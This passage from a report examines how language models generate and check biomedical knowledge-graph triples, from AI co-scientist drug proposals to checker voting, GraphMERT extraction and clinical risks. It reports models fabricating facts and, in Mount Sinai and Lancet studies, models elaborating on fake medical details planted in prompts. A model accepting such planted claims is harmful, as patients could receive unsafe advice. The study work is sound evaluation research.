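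GPT-4 also gave a flawed rationale for that pair. It wrote that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes, apparently because the drug stops fungi from making ergosterol, but human cells don't make ergosterol. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about this directly, it answered correctly. In another case, it argued that cimetidine would help by reducing stomach acid, which is irrelevant to breast cells in a dish. A positive experimental result therefore doesn't confirm the explanation that came with the proposal.

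Abdel-Rehim and colleagues searched the cancer literature and found none of the 12 original drug pairs, so the combinations were probably new. Much of the evidence behind them already existed, including other researchers' tests of several of the individual drugs on MCF7 cells.

### Co-Scientist's drugs for leukaemia

Co-Scientist, built on Google's Gemini models, searches the literature, generates hypotheses, compares them in simulated debates and revises the best ones. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked drugs for leukaemia and chose five to test. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

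The three successes out of five do not measure the system's precision, because experts chose the five and nobody tested the other 25. Researchers had already tried binimetinib for leukaemia in a phase II trial, where it had limited benefit for patients whose disease had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment, which the cell experiments could not test.

Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one worked: KIRA6, a laboratory compound that blocks a protein called IRE1α. Other researchers had already explored that protein as a target in leukaemia, but not with KIRA6. The amounts needed to halve cell growth, in nanomolar, were:

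| Cells | Type | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | control | 180 |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells, but in two of the four leukaemia lines the drug was less potent than in the control cells. They also tested seven drug combinations. Most results in MOLM-13 cells showed the drugs strengthening each other, but in KG-1a cells some of the drugs worked against each other.

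The control cells show whether a drug is selective, but they don't show whether the system chose better than chance. Many drugs inhibit cancer cells in a dish at a high enough dose. If a quarter of randomly chosen drugs passed the same test, five random drugs would produce at least three successes about 10% of the time. A laboratory could measure the real rate by also testing random drugs from the same list, without telling staff which drugs the system had proposed. *When AI Does Science* (2025) similarly compares claims about cancer genes made by KOSMOS, an autonomous AI system, with simple null models that estimate what chance alone would produce.

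*Nature* published a paper by Ghareeb and colleagues describing another system on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. The system had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration. According to Nature Asia, such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### The dispute over novelty

The liver experiment compared Co-Scientist's choices of drug targets with a human's. Co-Scientist suggested blocking HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1, three kinds of protein that control gene activity. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the study, read the literature and chose two others. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 reduced scarring in miniature livers without harming the cells, while the DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Neither of Peltz's choices worked. This is encouraging, but randomly assigning three of the five targets to Co-Scientist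 would have given it both effective ones 30% of the time.

The most promising drug was vorinostat, which is approved for cancer and blocks HDACs. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring, measured by changes in how cells package their DNA, not by the amount of scar tissue.

Critics questioned whether any of this was new. "The drugs identified are all well established to be antifibrotic," Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist*. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier studies in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a handful of papers had already linked one of the drugs to the disease. Ning Ding and colleagues had also proposed BRD4 as a target in 2015, in *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic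 target for liver fibrosis*, which reported results with JQ1, one of the drugs that Guan and colleagues tested.

These relations had therefore already been published, though they may well have been uncurated. The experiment still added evidence from human tissue, and finding a neglected result can be valuable to a curator. But finding one isn't evidence that the system can infer a relation nobody has reported.

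José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. The DNA attaches to tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that when the team gave Co-Scientist the question, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

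The team had also given the system their 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages infecting the same cell. Penadés later said that everything needed for the answer was already in print, but in separate pieces. That makes the test a successful modern version of Swanson's method, but it covered only one question, and the people who wrote that question already knew the answer.

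A model can easily mistake an old idea for a new one. Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing component of their system, Co-Scientist, a set of published ideas, which should have scored low for novelty. The ideas averaged 6.14 out of 10 when the component relied on memory and 2.38 when it could search the web. Even with search, the system reads mainly open-access papers and sees few negative results. It could present an idea as new if the only paper on it is behind a paywall, or if a laboratory tried it without success and never published the result.

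## Checking proposed triples before they enter a graph

A curator who receives a batch of proposed triples has to separate the true ones from the fabricated ones, and most projects use software or reviewers to filter the batch first. The six main checks appear below, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type and vocabulary rules | wheezing, treats, asthma | propranolol, treats, asthma |
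| Repeated sampling | a wrong drug that the model names in 10 of 50 runs | a wrong drug that it names in 45 of 50 |
| A second model | a mistake peculiar to the first model | a mistake that both models learned from similar text |
| A trusted graph | propranolol, treats, asthma, if the graph records the contraindication | a mistake in the graph itself |
| Retrieved evidence | a treatment that failed in a published trial | a claim that rests on a flawed paper |
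| Human review | a true fact that lost an important condition | a plausible detail outside the reviewer's field |

### Type and vocabulary rules

Software can apply type rules to millions of triples with little computation. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists errors from a graph that Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, extracted from diabetes papers. One was "diabetes, has finding site, urban area". In the UMLS, a finding site is a part of the body, so a type rule would reject this triple.

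The same rule would miss a reversed triple in which both entities are disorders, such as "ischemic stroke, cause of, protein S deficiency". Protein S deficiency is a clotting disorder that can lead to a stroke.

Rules can also reject true triples if the ontology is incomplete. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Das, Atmakuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that rejects "tumour, has marker, HER2" if the ontology's list of permitted markers omits HER2. HER2 is a real marker in breast cancer, so the list would need correcting.

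### Repeated sampling

A model's errors sometimes change from run to run, so software can repeat a prompt many times and keep only the triples that recur. *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with about ten million PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2023. Qwen2.5-32B processed each abstract 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, and software kept a triple if it appeared in at least 60% of the outputs. About a third of the abstracts produced a usable triple. Merging duplicates and resolving conflicts left 2.97 million triples in the graph.

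The cut-off of at least 30 out of 50 runs mainly amplifies the model's existing tendencies. If the runs are independent, a triple that the model writes half of the time has a 10% chance of passing, and one that it writes 70% of the time has a 95% chance, regardless of whether either triple is true.

Zhang and colleagues also raise a triple's confidence score whenever another abstract repeats it. If the existing score is s and the new one is s′, the combined score is:

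1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′)

Two abstracts with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 give a combined score of 1 − (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.97. This formula treats the abstracts as independent evidence, which they often are not. Four abstracts with the minimum score of 0.6 also give 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97, even if three of them repeat a claim from the fourth.

To avoid contradictions, the graph keeps only one relation for each pair of entities. This rule can discard true facts. Flecainide, for example, treats irregular heart rhythms and can also cause them.

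### A second model

In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) kept a proposed triple only if two models agreed it was accurate. They split a standard textbook into passages of about 300 tokens (words or word fragments) and had Qwen3-14B extract triples from them, using a fixed list of 40 relations. Two models from other developers, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, then judged each triple's accuracy in the context of the textbook. This check removed 1,843 of the 8,000 triples (23%).

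Those counts don't show how well the filter worked, because Stephen and Jha report no human check of the triples it kept or removed. One example triple in their paper, "dopamine, inhibits, striatum", is at best partly true. Dopamine inhibits some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and excites others.

The expanded graph had 19,755 triples. A model trained with it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on neuroscience questions, 89.5% to 84.8%. However, the questions came from the same graph, so any false triple in it could also be in the answer key.

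To estimate the effect of such a filter, we need to know how often a model accepts true triples and how often it accepts false ones. Some of the best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had two experts with PhDs rate 2,767 triples from 1,000 abstracts. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which had not extracted the triples, rated them too. Each expert rated just over 86% as correct or likely correct. Measured against the experts' ratings, the models had a precision and recall of about 95%.

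These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the triples were valid. A judge that accepted every triple would have a precision of 86%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 92%.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, the models accepted about 31% of the invalid triples. Out of 1,000 triples, about 860 would be valid, and a judge with 95% recall would accept 817 of them. At 95% precision, it would also accept 43 of the 140 invalid triples.

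Zhang and colleagues' other measure of agreement is consistent with this estimate. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of triples on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if they rated independently. In the reconstruction, p₀ is 91.4% and pₑ is 75.9%, so κ is about 0.64. Zhang and colleagues report κ values above 0.6 for most pairs of raters.

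The judges in this test could read the abstract. They would probably do worse with a triple generated from memory, which comes without one.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a model proposes 60 true triples and 40 false ones, and a checker accepts 95% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The checker would accept 57 true triples and 12 false ones, raising precision from 60% to 83%.

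The value of a second checker depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. If the errors are independent, it rejects 70% of the 12 remaining false triples, and precision rises to 94%. If the errors are identical, it accepts all 12 again, and precision stays at 83%. The table extends the calculation to other cases:

| Rule | True triples kept | False triples kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 40 | 60% |
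| One checker | 57 | 12 | 83% |
| Two must both accept, identical errors | 57 | 12 | 83% |
| Two must both accept, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 55.6 | 7.8 | 88% |
| Two must both accept, independent errors | 54.2 | 3.6 | 94% |
| Two of three must accept, independent errors | 59.6 | 8.6 | 87% |
| Two of three must accept, but one accepts everything | 59.9 | 20.4 | 75% |

Under these assumptions, the neuroscience filter's results could be explained by its two models making either independent or identical errors. If the errors were independent, about 98% of the triples the filter kept would be true, but so would about 650 of the 1,843 it removed. If the errors were identical, only 89% of the kept triples and about 290 of the removed ones would be true.

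Real models probably fall between the two extremes, because they learn from much of the same text.

### Three models and a vote

Das and colleagues accept a triple if at least two of three models validate it. They used 40 cancer reports, half on pancreatic cancer and half on breast cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the triples, and the validators were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini itself, so the extractor votes on its own output. If Gemini accepts everything it extracted, each triple needs only one more vote. In that case, shown in the last row of the table above, the vote gives lower precision than a single independent checker.

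The pipeline also calculates a trust score:

T = λ₁R + λ₂C + λ₃J

R measures support from evidence, C measures consistency across differently worded prompts, and J is a model's rating of plausibility. The weights λ add to 1, and software keeps triples that score at least about 0.65. With equal weights, a triple with no supporting evidence but perfect scores for consistency and plausibility would still pass, at 0.67. A fabricated triple that the model repeats confidently could get those scores.

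The paper's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, so its highest scores are weak evidence that the graph is accurate. Scores for factual correctness were 98–100% for Gemini, 94–96% for Grok and 85–92% for GPT-4o. In a separate check of the extracted attributes, such as tumour size or weight loss, about 73% were correct. In another table, the share of correct attributes is 97.5% for Gemini, 75.3% for Grok and 18.0% for GPT-4o.

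The models' correctness scores were also correlated across patients, at 0.88 between Gemini and Grok and about 0.7 between GPT-4o and each of the others. Das and colleagues interpret this as strong alignment, but it could equally mean that the models share errors, which would make the vote a weaker check than it seems. The correlations can't show which is true, because they compare whole reports and some reports are harder than others.

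One way to test a checker is to run it on triples that curators have already approved. Belova and colleagues did this with triples from the UMLS. Qwen3-32B rated only 53.4% of them valid, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 82.5% valid. Used as a filter, Qwen3-32B would have rejected nearly half of these curated triples.

### Comparison with a trusted graph

Software can also look up each triple in an existing graph. A match supports the triple, and a contradiction, such as a recorded contraindication, counts against it. The most common result for a new triple is no match and no contradiction, because the graph has nothing on that pair of entities.

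KGARevion, a question-answering system that Xiaorui Su, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues presented in 2025, makes this comparison part of a loop. A language model writes triples that bear on a medical question. A second component, trained on a knowledge graph, reviews them, and the system tries to revise any that fail before it answers. If the graph doesn't contain a term in a triple, the system keeps the triple instead of treating it as false. This avoids the closed-world mistake, but it also lets through fabricated triples about unfamiliar terms. Su and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the final answers, not the precision of the triples that passed.

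Trusted graphs also contain errors. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) includes 225 checks of the Clinical Knowledge Graph, a large graph centred on proteins. Each check concerned an entry, an attribute of an entry, an existing relation or a possible missing relation. Annotators compared the graph with current databases and papers and found a problem in 96 cases (43%). This is not the graph's error rate, because the checks were not a random sample and the problems include obsolete entries and missing relations. Still, software that checked proposed triples against this graph would have rejected some true ones and accepted some outdated ones.

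Lin and colleagues then built a system of three agents, or copies of a language model with different roles, to find these problems automatically. One planned the work, one queried the graph, and one searched databases and papers. With GPT-4, the system was right in 61.5% of checks against papers and 64.5% of checks against databases. A system that always answered that the graph was right would have scored 57% over the full set of 225. With Llama 3 70B, the scores were about 40%, partly because the agents often found the answer but kept exchanging messages without returning it. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model would probably do much better.

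### Retrieved evidence

A literature search can help check triples that no graph contains. Software turns the triple into a claim, retrieves passages that may be relevant, and has a model judge whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. This is a much stronger test than checking whether two terms appear in the same abstract, because an abstract reporting that a treatment failed mentions both terms but should count against the claim.

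Lin and colleagues tested this step separately, using 1,385 biomedical claims and 5,664 abstracts. One claim, which the evidence refuted, was that blood thinners are safe for trauma patients. GPT-4 judged 83.9% of the claims correctly, and GLM-4 judged 86.9% correctly. Since the evidence supported 65% of the claims, a program that always answered "support" would have scored 65%.

In the same study, Qwen1.5-7B judged 72.5% of the claims correctly but quoted the right passage for only 39.1%, so it must have reached many of its verdicts by guessing or from memory. If the same model had also generated the triples from memory, a check from memory would add little, because the model could repeat its original mistake. Software can guard against this by requiring a quotation and confirming that it appears in the source, although the model can still misread a genuine quotation.

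A triple for which the search finds no evidence stays open, since it may be an unpublished relation.

### Human review

An expert can notice that a trial was too small, or that a drug worked only in combination with another, but experts are too slow to check everything. Zhang and colleagues consider a full review of their graph infeasible. At one minute per triple, checking its 2.97 million triples would take one person almost 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work.

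Projects can save time by sending reviewers only the triples on which checkers disagree. The two independent checkers in the earlier example would disagree on about 6 true triples and 17 false ones. If the reviewers judged all of them correctly, the graph would keep almost all 60 true triples instead of 54. But it would also keep the four false triples that both checkers accepted, since no reviewer would see them.

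Sending reviewers only the triples on which the checkers disagree fails completely if the checkers make identical errors, because they never disagree and the false triples they accept enter the graph unreviewed. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the triples that every checker accepted. If 17% of those are false, a sample of 30 from a large batch will contain about five false ones on average and has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

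Das and colleagues, whose pipeline relies on models throughout, still call expert validation essential for ambiguous or specialised triples.

### Extraction as an alternative to memory

Many of these checks are easier if the model extracts triples from a document. But a model can accurately extract a false claim from a bad paper, so comparing a triple with its source passage shows only whether the passage supports it. Extraction can work very well when the documents are reliable and consistently structured, as it did for MEDAKA, a graph built from drug leaflets.

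Belova and colleagues designed GraphMERT to extract triples from less regular text. It has only 80 million parameters, compared with 32 billion for Qwen3-32B, and doesn't write sentences. It predicts hidden words from the words on both sides of them. The process has five steps:

1. Belova and colleagues collected 350,000 abstracts of diabetes papers and a starting set of 28,533 UMLS triples with 28 relations.
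2. Software divided the abstracts into sequences of 128 tokens and gave each token seven empty slots. Where a sequence mentioned the subject of a relevant UMLS triple, the software put the triple's object in the slots and recorded the relation.
3. During training, the software hid some of the words and some of the objects, and GraphMERT learned to predict both.
4. To find new triples, Qwen3-32B picked out medical terms in each sequence and relations that might apply to them. GraphMERT predicted the 20 most likely tokens for each missing object.
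5. Qwen3-32B combined some of those tokens into a phrase. Software rejected phrases that contained any other token, triples that were not similar enough to their source text, and duplicates.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_text + L_object

GraphMERT is trained with two losses, and each is larger when the model gives a low probability to the correct hidden tokens. The first loss trains it on the language of the abstracts, and the second trains it on how the relations work. A separate layer combines the subject and object tokens in a way that depends on the relation, so "is a" and "cause of" lead to different predictions for the same subject.

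One abstract was about naringenin, a compound in citrus fruit. For the relation "is a", GraphMERT's 20 tokens included "flavonoid", the class of compounds naringenin belongs to, and the process produced the correct triple "naringenin, is a, flavonoid". For "plays role", it produced "naringenin, plays role, therapeutic role", which gives a curator almost no information.

### GraphMERT's results on diabetes

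Belova and colleagues compared GraphMERT with a baseline in which Qwen3-32B extracted triples by itself. They also took samples of 100,000 triples from two other models. A judge model then decided whether each triple was well formed, informative and supported by its source text:

| Graph | Triples judged | Accepted by Qwen3-32B | Accepted by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 138,201 | 69.8% | 79.7% |
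| Qwen3-32B (baseline) | 515,460 | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100,000 | 46.4% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 100,000 | 79.4% | 73.3% |

In the main result, GraphMERT scored 69.8% for factuality and the baseline scored 40.2%, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Qwen3-32B then removed triples it classified as invalid, such as those that misused a relation. The scores then rose to 76.9% for GraphMERT and 55.6% for the baseline.

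Belova and colleagues compared two methods of extracting triples from the same diabetes abstracts, with extraction by Qwen3-32B as the baseline. They did not measure the accuracy of triples that a model produces from memory, so their results don't support the broad conclusion that people should avoid graphs generated by language models in fields such as medicine and law.

Models also did all the scoring. In the main comparison, Qwen3-32B produced the baseline, helped GraphMERT and judged both. It accepted more triples from Grok 4 Fast, a much larger model, than from GraphMERT. Among the triples Gemini gave a verdict on, it accepted 90% of Grok's and 81% of GraphMERT's. Its acceptance rate across all triples was lower for Grok because it gave no verdict on 18.7% of Grok's triples, compared with 2.0% of GraphMERT's. A stronger language model may therefore extract triples at least as accurately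 as GraphMERT does.

GraphMERT's special layer for relations explains little of its lead over the baseline. When Belova and colleagues removed it, the factuality score fell only from 69.8% to 68.3%. The similarity filter in the last step probably matters more. It discarded 91% of the candidates that reached it and kept those closest in meaning to their source, and a judge is more likely to find such candidates supported. Belova and colleagues describe no such filter for the baseline.

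Higher precision also came with fewer triples. Before cleaning, the judge accepted about 207,000 triples from the baseline and 96,000 from GraphMERT, counting repeats. Cleaning reduced the baseline's accepted triples to about 123,000. If the judge's verdicts stayed the same, cleaning removed about 84,000 triples that the same model had accepted.

Errors in the GraphMERT graph were often vague or incomplete triples, such as "gestational diabetes mellitus, associated with, twin", where the object should have been "twin pregnancy". The baseline graph more often misused or reversed a relation. A reviewer can easily spot an incomplete phrase, but a reversed cause may look plausible. GraphMERT also made some of these more serious errors, such as "diabetes mellitus, cause of, tuberculosis". Diabetes only raises the risk of tuberculosis, which is caused by a bacterium.

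Some apparent errors depend on the ontology's conventions. For obesity and diabetes, Qwen3-32B proposed seven relations, including "cause of" and "part of". Belova and colleagues reject all seven and accept only "associated with". Most doctors would also reject "part of", but many would say that obesity helps to cause type 2 diabetes.

Every GraphMERT triple comes with the text sequence that produced it, which reviewers can check first. The sequence doesn't always support the triple, because GraphMERT can predict an object that it learned from other abstracts. The link to the source is therefore useful as provenance only if someone checks that the source contains the fact.

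### Extraction from clinical notes

Facts are harder to extract from doctors' notes than from published abstracts. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), Arsenyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues used notes from an eye clinic in California that were full of typing errors and undefined abbreviations. One reads "there is some heme OD .. ?", which probably refers to blood in the right eye. They tested twelve models on 320 notes about age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The models had to find the disease's treatments, risk factors, and associated symptoms and tests.

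BioGPT was one of seven models in a study by Arsenyan and colleagues that work by continuing a text, and one of the four that the researchers could not use. They report that some models of this type fabricated answers even though the note was in the prompt. Others gave correct answers that did not come from the note, or wrote such long and repetitive answers that software could not turn them into triples. A correct answer from outside the note is still a problem, because a graph would cite the note as its source.

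In one example, a model received a note about "ARMD", a common abbreviation for age-related macular degeneration. Its output gave "argon laser photocoagulation for macular degeneration" as another possible meaning, although that phrase does not match the letters. The model then declined to answer, even though the note mentioned possible vision loss.

More detailed instructions made the other three models usable. The prompt told them to use only the note, specified the format of the answer and allowed "I do not know". These are the results for treatments and risk factors with that prompt:

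| Model | Treatments: precision | Treatments: recall | Risk factors: precision | Risk factors: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2 | 98% | 100% | 84% | 88% |
| WizardLM-70B | 78% | 100% | 61% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| Vicuna-33B | 63% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

FLAN-UL2 did best although it has only 20 billion parameters. Unlike the other models, it uses one part to process the prompt and another to write the answer. All of these models are now old, and the test was small. Annotators identified only about eight risk factors, so each one a model missed lowered its recall by about 12 percentage points.

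The 98% for treatments also looks too high. Arsenyan and colleagues published a list of treatments that FLAN-UL2 found with a slightly simpler prompt, for which they report the same 98%. One of its twelve entries is "lack drusen", which describes an eye without the deposits typical of the disease. A single wrong entry out of twelve would lower precision to 92%.

Another entry is spinach. A doctor may well have recommended it in the notes, in which case the model extracted the advice correctly. But a doctor's dietary advice is not evidence that spinach treats the disease, so the notes cannot support the triple "spinach, treats, macular degeneration".

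## What clinical use requires

A fabricated triple becomes dangerous when prescribing software retrieves it and a doctor follows the resulting advice.

### From a false triple to a prescription

One of ChatGPT's wrong identifiers in the study by Hamed and colleagues would have produced the false triple "fluoxetine, treats, restless legs syndrome". Suppose a hospital's prescribing software uses a graph with that triple, and a doctor sees a patient who has both depression and restless legs.

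| Stage | What happens | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Software adds the triple to the graph | Comparing the name behind the identifier with the name the model wrote |
| Query | The software looks up treatments for restless legs and retrieves gabapentin enacarbil, pramipexole and fluoxetine | A filter that drops any treatment without a trial or guideline behind it |
| Recommendation | A language model ranks fluoxetine first because the patient also has depression | A literature search, which would find reports of antidepressants making restless legs worse |
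| Decision | The doctor prescribes fluoxetine | A link to the source of each suggestion, which fluoxetine would lack |
| Follow-up | The patient's legs get worse, and the doctor blames the disease and raises the dose | Reviewing the patient's drugs as a possible cause |

The error becomes harder to notice by the time it reaches the doctor. The query result lists fluoxetine alongside two drugs that US regulators have approved for the condition. The recommendation then adds the sensible-sounding reason that one drug could treat both problems.

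A false triple can also produce the same bad advice for every patient with the same two diagnoses, whereas a chatbot might give a different answer the next time. Deleting the triple stops this, but to find the patients already affected, the hospital needs a log that links each recommendation to the triples it was based on.

### How much error each use can tolerate

Suppose a triple has a probability p of being true. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is true and a cost C if it is false. On average, acting is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

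p > C / (B + C)

The values in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be:

| Use | Benefit if true | Cost if false | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting research leads | a finding worth 50 experiments | 1 experiment | 2% |
| Drafting entries for curators | 15 minutes saved | 5 minutes wasted | 25% |
| Advising on a patient | 1 unit of health | 19 units of health | 95% |

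A laboratory can work with leads that are mostly false, as long as each test is cheap and somebody does test them.

Curators will mistakenly accept some false draft triples, which is a bigger problem than wasted time. If a curator accepts every true triple and 5% of the false ones, about 2% of the accepted triples are false when 70 of 100 drafts are true, and about 10% when only 30 are.

The threshold is high when a good treatment already exists, because an unproven one offers little extra benefit, and lower for a patient who has run out of options. It applies to each triple rather than to the batch, because a batch with 95% precision could combine very reliable statements about common treatments with much less reliable ones about contraindications.

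### GraphCare's predictions from patient records

An imperfect graph can still be useful. *GraphCare* used one to predict what would happen to hospital patients. It asked GPT-4 for about 100 triples on each of 785 conditions, procedures and drug classes, and repeated each request three times. This produced 65,993 distinct triples. *GraphCare* then added 29,334 triples about the same concepts from the UMLS and merged similar names, which left 40,496 triples in the combined graph.

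After merging, there were 31,325 triples from GPT-4 and 12,421 from the UMLS, so by subtraction only about 3,250 were in both. Measured against this UMLS sample, GPT-4's precision would be roughly 10%. But a medical professional who worked with the team rated the factual accuracy of GPT-4's triples highly, with averages between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5 for 50 random concepts of each type. The combined graph scored between 4.6 and 4.9.

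Medical professionals also helped to remove inaccurate or misleading content. They deleted 27 groups of nodes, along with their 3,393 triples, and another 539 individual triples. These numbers don't give an error rate, because deleting a node also deletes any true triples attached to it.

For each patient, software joined the parts of the graph that matched the conditions, procedures and, for some tasks, drugs in the patient's record. A neural network then learned from past patients how much weight to give each part. The researchers tested it on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston:

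| Prediction | Measure | MIMIC-III: best other method | MIMIC-III: GraphCare | MIMIC-IV: best other method | MIMIC-IV: GraphCare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by the next visit | AUC | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.696 | 0.731 |
| Readmission within 15 days | AUC | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Length of stay | F1 | 35.0% | 37.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% |
| Drugs prescribed | F1 | 63.7% | 66.8% | 60.4% | 63.9% |

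GraphCare did best on every task. The 17.6% improvement in predicting deaths on MIMIC-III given in the summary is relative to the average of the other methods. GraphCare's AUC was 0.088 higher than that of the best other method. About 0.025 of that came from the custom neural network, since a standard graph network scored 0.678 with the same graph.

The last task is called drug recommendation, but it measures how well the system predicted what doctors had prescribed. A high score therefore shows that the system agrees with past practice, not that the drugs helped.

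### Why better predictions do not validate each triple

Predictions can improve for reasons unrelated to whether the triples are true. GraphCare also tested a larger sample from the UMLS, which raised the combined graph to 104,460 triples. Scores fell on all four tasks in both collections. On MIMIC-III, the F1 score for drugs dropped to 63.4%, slightly below the best method that used no such graph. Most of the added triples were presumably true, since they came from a curated source, but they were less relevant to the predictions.

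A triple can improve or worsen the network's predictions whether or not it is true. "Wheezing, causes, asthma" reverses cause and effect, but it can still help because it connects two concepts that tend to occur in the same patients, and the network needs only that association. The network can also learn to give a useless triple almost no weight, in which case the score is not evidence about that triple.

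Rare errors are also hard to detect from average accuracy. If a false triple affects two patients in 1,000 and makes the prediction wrong for both, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. GraphCare's accuracy in predicting length of stay varied by more than that between repeated runs.

In one example, the system correctly predicted the death of a patient with bronchiectasis and pneumonia. A node for lung cancer connected the two conditions in the patient's graph, and removing it noticeably reduced performance. The node apparently came from the general graph, not the patient's record, so its importance to the prediction was no reason to think that the patient had lung cancer.

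A more direct test of the triples would be to replace a random share of them with false ones and measure how far the prediction scores fell. If the scores barely changed, good predictions would be very little evidence of the graph's accuracy. The researchers say GraphCare is intended for research and is not certified for clinical use.

### How much answers depend on the graph

GraphCare's network can learn from patients' outcomes which parts of a graph to ignore. A language model that retrieves triples to answer a question usually has no such feedback. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2026) measured how much retrieval changes the answers by asking models 798 questions about which gene matters most to how a drug treats a disease. The models answered first from memory and then with triples added to the prompt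 from a network of 61 biomedical databases.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with the graph | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.0% | 75.8% | 245 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 78.6% | 119 | 49 |

Retrieval from the graph turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong for 37% of the questions with GPT-4o mini and 21% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the larger model, had fewer errors to correct, but retrieval made about as many of its right answers wrong as it did for GPT-4o mini. If that pattern continued, retrieval could improve a much stronger model's accuracy only slightly, or even reduce it. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising when retrieved facts are irrelevant.

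Joy and Su examined the cases in which the graph made GPT-4o mini's answers worse. In most of them, either the useful fact was buried among less specific ones or the graph lacked the necessary relation. The graph's effect also varied by question type, with no significant difference overall on 842 questions that asked for a drug, given a disease and a biological process.

These errors occurred with established databases. Joy and Su did not add false triples, so their results show that models rely on a graph but not how the models would respond to a false triple.

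### False details planted in prompts

Other researchers have tested something similar by planting false details in clinical prompts. A fabricated triple that software retrieves would reach the model in much the same way.

*Multi model assurance analysis*, a 2025 study from Mount Sinai in New York, used 300 invented patient cases that doctors had checked. Each contained one made-up test, sign or disease, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). Six models accepted and elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding a short caution to the prompt reduced the problem, but Medical Economics (2025) reports that even the best safeguards did not eliminate it.

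Mahmud Omar and colleagues followed this with a much larger test in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts based on discharge notes, invented cases and social media posts, all containing false medical information. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the senior researcher Eyal Klang warns that a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. He thinks a claim's style affects the models more than its correctness. If so, models could be especially likely to accept a triple from a hospital's own graph, because it looks like an official record.

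Not every error of this kind would change a patient's treatment. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models without web search, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions contained a fabrication, such as a type of brace that doesn't exist.

Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could alter treatment. The models differed less in how often they made these serious errors (10% to 16%) than in how often they hallucinated at all (73% to 100%).

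The 13% rate of serious errors depends partly on the mix of questions. Under the scoring rules, nearly all of these errors had to come from the 225 answers to questions with a false detail. If all 65 did, the rate for those questions was 29%. Allaf and Ozcan also chose the severity levels themselves, and they warn that the test does not represent ordinary use.

Most of the less serious errors were citations that software could not verify. Allaf and Ozcan rank these lowest because a doctor who cannot trace a reference may still have received sound advice. They should rank higher in a knowledge graph, because a reviewer would use the citation to discover that a triple is false and cannot do so if the citation is invented.

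### When a model writes the graph that corrects it

Developers often connect language models to knowledge graphs to reduce hallucination. This works best when the graph's facts come from a source other than the model. If the model generated the triples without consulting outside sources, retrieving them later just returns its own earlier answers, including the false ones.

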